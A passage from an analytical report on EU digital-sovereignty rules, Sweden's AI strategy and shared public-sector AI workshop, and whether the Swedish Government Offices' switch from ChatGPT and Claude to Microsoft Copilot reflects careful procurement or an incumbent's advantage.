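|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from countries outside the EU | Probably, through a "sovereign cloud" arrangement |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | Generally not, unless the Commission recognises its home country |
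| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no outside interference | Very unlikely |

About 70 per cent of public sector activities would fall under level 1, the lowest, according to Warso and Irion. Copilot should count as a cloud service under the act, since the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) includes office software in that category. It could then probably meet level 1 if its processing stayed in Europe. Claude bought directly from Anthropic, which stores API data in the United States, would have more difficulty. Level 1 could therefore strengthen Microsoft's position against a smaller American competitor, although the Commission wants to reduce dependence on the largest suppliers.

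Warso and Irion think the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than change it. An activity would need a link to "the preservation of public order" to qualify for a higher level. They fear that the levels would become a ceiling, so an authority that wanted stricter requirements for its budget drafts might struggle to justify them. They recommend removing the public-order condition, or at least defining it broadly, and making it normal for public bodies to use several suppliers.

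Warso and Irion also found a gap that matters for chatbots. The proposal limits how companies controlled from outside the EU may train AI on data that a service generates, but it does not clearly cover everything a customer enters. They would forbid suppliers to train on any of a public body's data without express permission. The business contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already come fairly close to that rule, so for their government customers the change would mostly turn a contractual promise into law.

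The act would also require authorities to consider "Union added value" alongside price when they compare bids for cloud and AI services, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). A Swedish platform would presumably score better than Microsoft on this criterion, though it might not deserve a very high score if it mostly passes questions on to American models. Its advantage would also depend on how much weight the authority gave the criterion.

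The proposal does not ban foreign suppliers. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes its approach as based on risk and procurement. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, still opposes it as discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Kasper Peters, 2026). Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecom operators, welcomes common sovereignty criteria and the use of public demand to support European suppliers. Many of its members sell cloud services, so both associations' positions match their members' commercial interests.

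Even the European companies support sovereignty requirements only up to a point. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that telecom operators like the direction of the European Parliament's draft report but object to making the requirements compulsory for private companies that run critical services. Such a rule could require the operators, which are willing to sell sovereign cloud services to governments, to buy them as well.

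In June, nine days after the Commission presented the proposal, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended, which gave the proposal unexpected publicity. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* treats the suspension as a concrete demonstration of Europe's dependence. The risk differs between the four routes. On a platform with several models, an administrator could move staff to another model the same day. Copilot customers would have to rely on Microsoft to switch models for them. An authority running an open-weight model on its own machines would not be affected, because nobody can withdraw files it has already downloaded.

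None of this was in force when the Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree on the text, so the final levels could be quite different. Members of the Parliament were still arguing for greater European control over essential technologies on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), and the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the act as a proposal a week later.

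In November 2025 the Commission also opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be subject to the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for very large platforms. These investigations concern competition, and a finding against Microsoft would not make it unlawful for a ministry to use Copilot.

### Sweden's AI strategy and the shared AI workshop

The Swedish government doesn't share the strictest view of digital sovereignty. Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges AI-strategi* (2026) aims to reduce Sweden's digital vulnerability while securing continued access to foreign suppliers' tools and platforms. Under the strategy, authorities should control the country's most critical functions and most sensitive data, but they also need modern cloud services that meet the legal and security requirements. Like the Ministry of Finance's cloud policy, the strategy leaves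 room for American products in routine work.

The government's strategy is for Sweden to be among the ten leading AI nations and the best in the world at using AI in public administration. According to the action plan, the government has given over 100 authorities, county boards and universities tasks or reporting duties on data and AI. Demand for AI from the Swedish public sector will therefore probably grow, even while individual authorities block particular websites.

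Small suppliers have had to answer a different set of questions from every authority. That could change with a shared "AI workshop" (*AI-verkstad*) for the public sector, which the government has asked the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency to set up. It is meant to provide shared, secure computing for AI, advice on procurement and law, and a place where public bodies can develop and share tools. Under the strategy, the foundations are due to be laid in 2026 and the whole workshop is due to be in place by 2030.

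Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden*, which presents the two agencies' final report to the government, describes a workshop that would set requirements and guidelines for companies that build AI services. This would let a company develop one service for many public bodies instead of adapting it to each one's specifications. The agencies also planned to offer a first group of quality-checked AI services during 2026. An authority could choose one of these more quickly than it could buy an unchecked product or build its own.

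The workshop would include a test environment with logging, traceability and data protection. Municipalities, regions and authorities could use it to test whether a particular service, model and way of running it suit work such as handling cases. Testing all three together makes sense because data sent to the same Claude model is handled differently in Copilot, in Amazon's cloud and on Anthropic's own website. A supplier that passed could show the results to later customers, much as Microsoft can now show the Danish assessment.

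Parliament gave each of the two agencies 100 million kronor to start the work in 2026. That is enough to build a test environment and check some products, but it is a modest sum for computing if many authorities want to run large models. The agencies proposed building the workshop in stages over five years.

The Tax Agency blocks some AI services on its own computers, and its officials are likely to bring the same caution to the requirements they write for suppliers. If they require European processing, for example, Anthropic would have to sell through Amazon or Google, or open its own European service. If they require only a sound agreement and good logging, the American companies' business plans could qualify fairly easily. The requirements could also favour large suppliers if meeting them takes a lot of paperwork, which is the opposite of what the agencies want.

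Neither the strategy nor the agencies' summary requires the Government Offices to follow the workshop's advice, but they could use it to assess a second chatbot with less work than starting from scratch.

### Sound procurement or an advantage for Microsoft

People can read the Swedish choice as ordinary, careful procurement, with a rule that any supplier can satisfy, or as an example of how an existing supplier wins the next contract and governments stay dependent on American technology. The people and organisations named in support of the second reading have argued about Europe's dependence in general, not about the Swedish block.

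Wettercrantz's notice is the best evidence for the first reading. Its rule concerns agreements and applies equally to American, French and Swedish services. KTH and the British Ministry of Justice found OpenAI's terms acceptable. The Offices' purchase from Intric shows that a small company can get a contract there.

CCIA's position indirectly supports this approach. If Peters is right that it is wrong to exclude a supplier because of its nationality, then a rule based on agreements and security is better. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic should put more effort into contracts, local staff and security reviews, as Microsoft did years ago.

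But a supplier can sign an agreement only if the authority wants one too. OpenAI can have a suitable contract ready and still not get an agreement if the Government Offices don't ask for an offer or don't have time to assess a second tool. The rule formally treats all suppliers the same, but Microsoft was in a much better position to meet it.

The second reading rests on this. The bundling that the anonymous provider described to the British competition regulator also supports it. The redirect at the Government Offices gives Copilot a further advantage, because it sends officials who type in ChatGPT's address out of habit to Copilot instead.

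In Heise's *Digital liberation*, a report on a vote for greater digital independence, the German Green MEP Alexandra Geese argues that Europe's security is not guaranteed while American companies subject to laws such as the CLOUD Act hold its data. By this standard the Swedish choice achieved very little, because text that used to go to OpenAI or Anthropic now goes to Microsoft. Warso and Irion would add that Europe became dependent on American companies by buying from one large supplier after another, and that public bodies should use several.

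This argument gives no reason to think the Government Offices should have kept ChatGPT and Claude, since they are American too. A government that accepted it would have to buy from Mistral or run open-weight models, which may be worse at some tasks.

Both readings can be true. Whether Microsoft's advantage is unfair depends on how the company got it, and judging that is the job of competition regulators, not of an authority that wants to protect its draft documents.

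### How much one authority's decision shows about the market

The direct revenue at stake is small. If the Government Offices bought the paid Copilot for all of their roughly 5,100 employees at Microsoft's launch price of $30 per person a month, they would pay about $1.8 million a year. If most staff have only Copilot Chat, Microsoft may earn almost nothing extra. The decision matters more to suppliers as an example, because other authorities may copy it without doing their own review.

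The choice shows that a government can block a popular chatbot from its computers without any known leak, technical fault or finding against the model. OpenAI and Anthropic can't rely on individual officials to bring their services into a ministry, as they often have with private companies, where employees try a tool first and the employer pays later. An authority with strict secrecy rules may block a service because officials have started using it this way.

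There is no sign that the Offices held a fair comparison of Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, so their decision cannot show that Copilot won one. The decision is also not evidence that European governments prefer Microsoft. Schleswig-Holstein is leaving the company, the British Ministry of Justice buys from OpenAI, and the French armed forces have chosen Mistral. These examples are not a representative sample either, because suppliers announce the contracts they win and rarely mention the ones they lose.

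Tender documents and licence counts from many authorities would be better evidence, as would data on how much staff use each tool once they have a choice. Ekot's survey of Swedish authorities was a start, but a supplier would learn more from a list of what each authority bought instead and on what terms.
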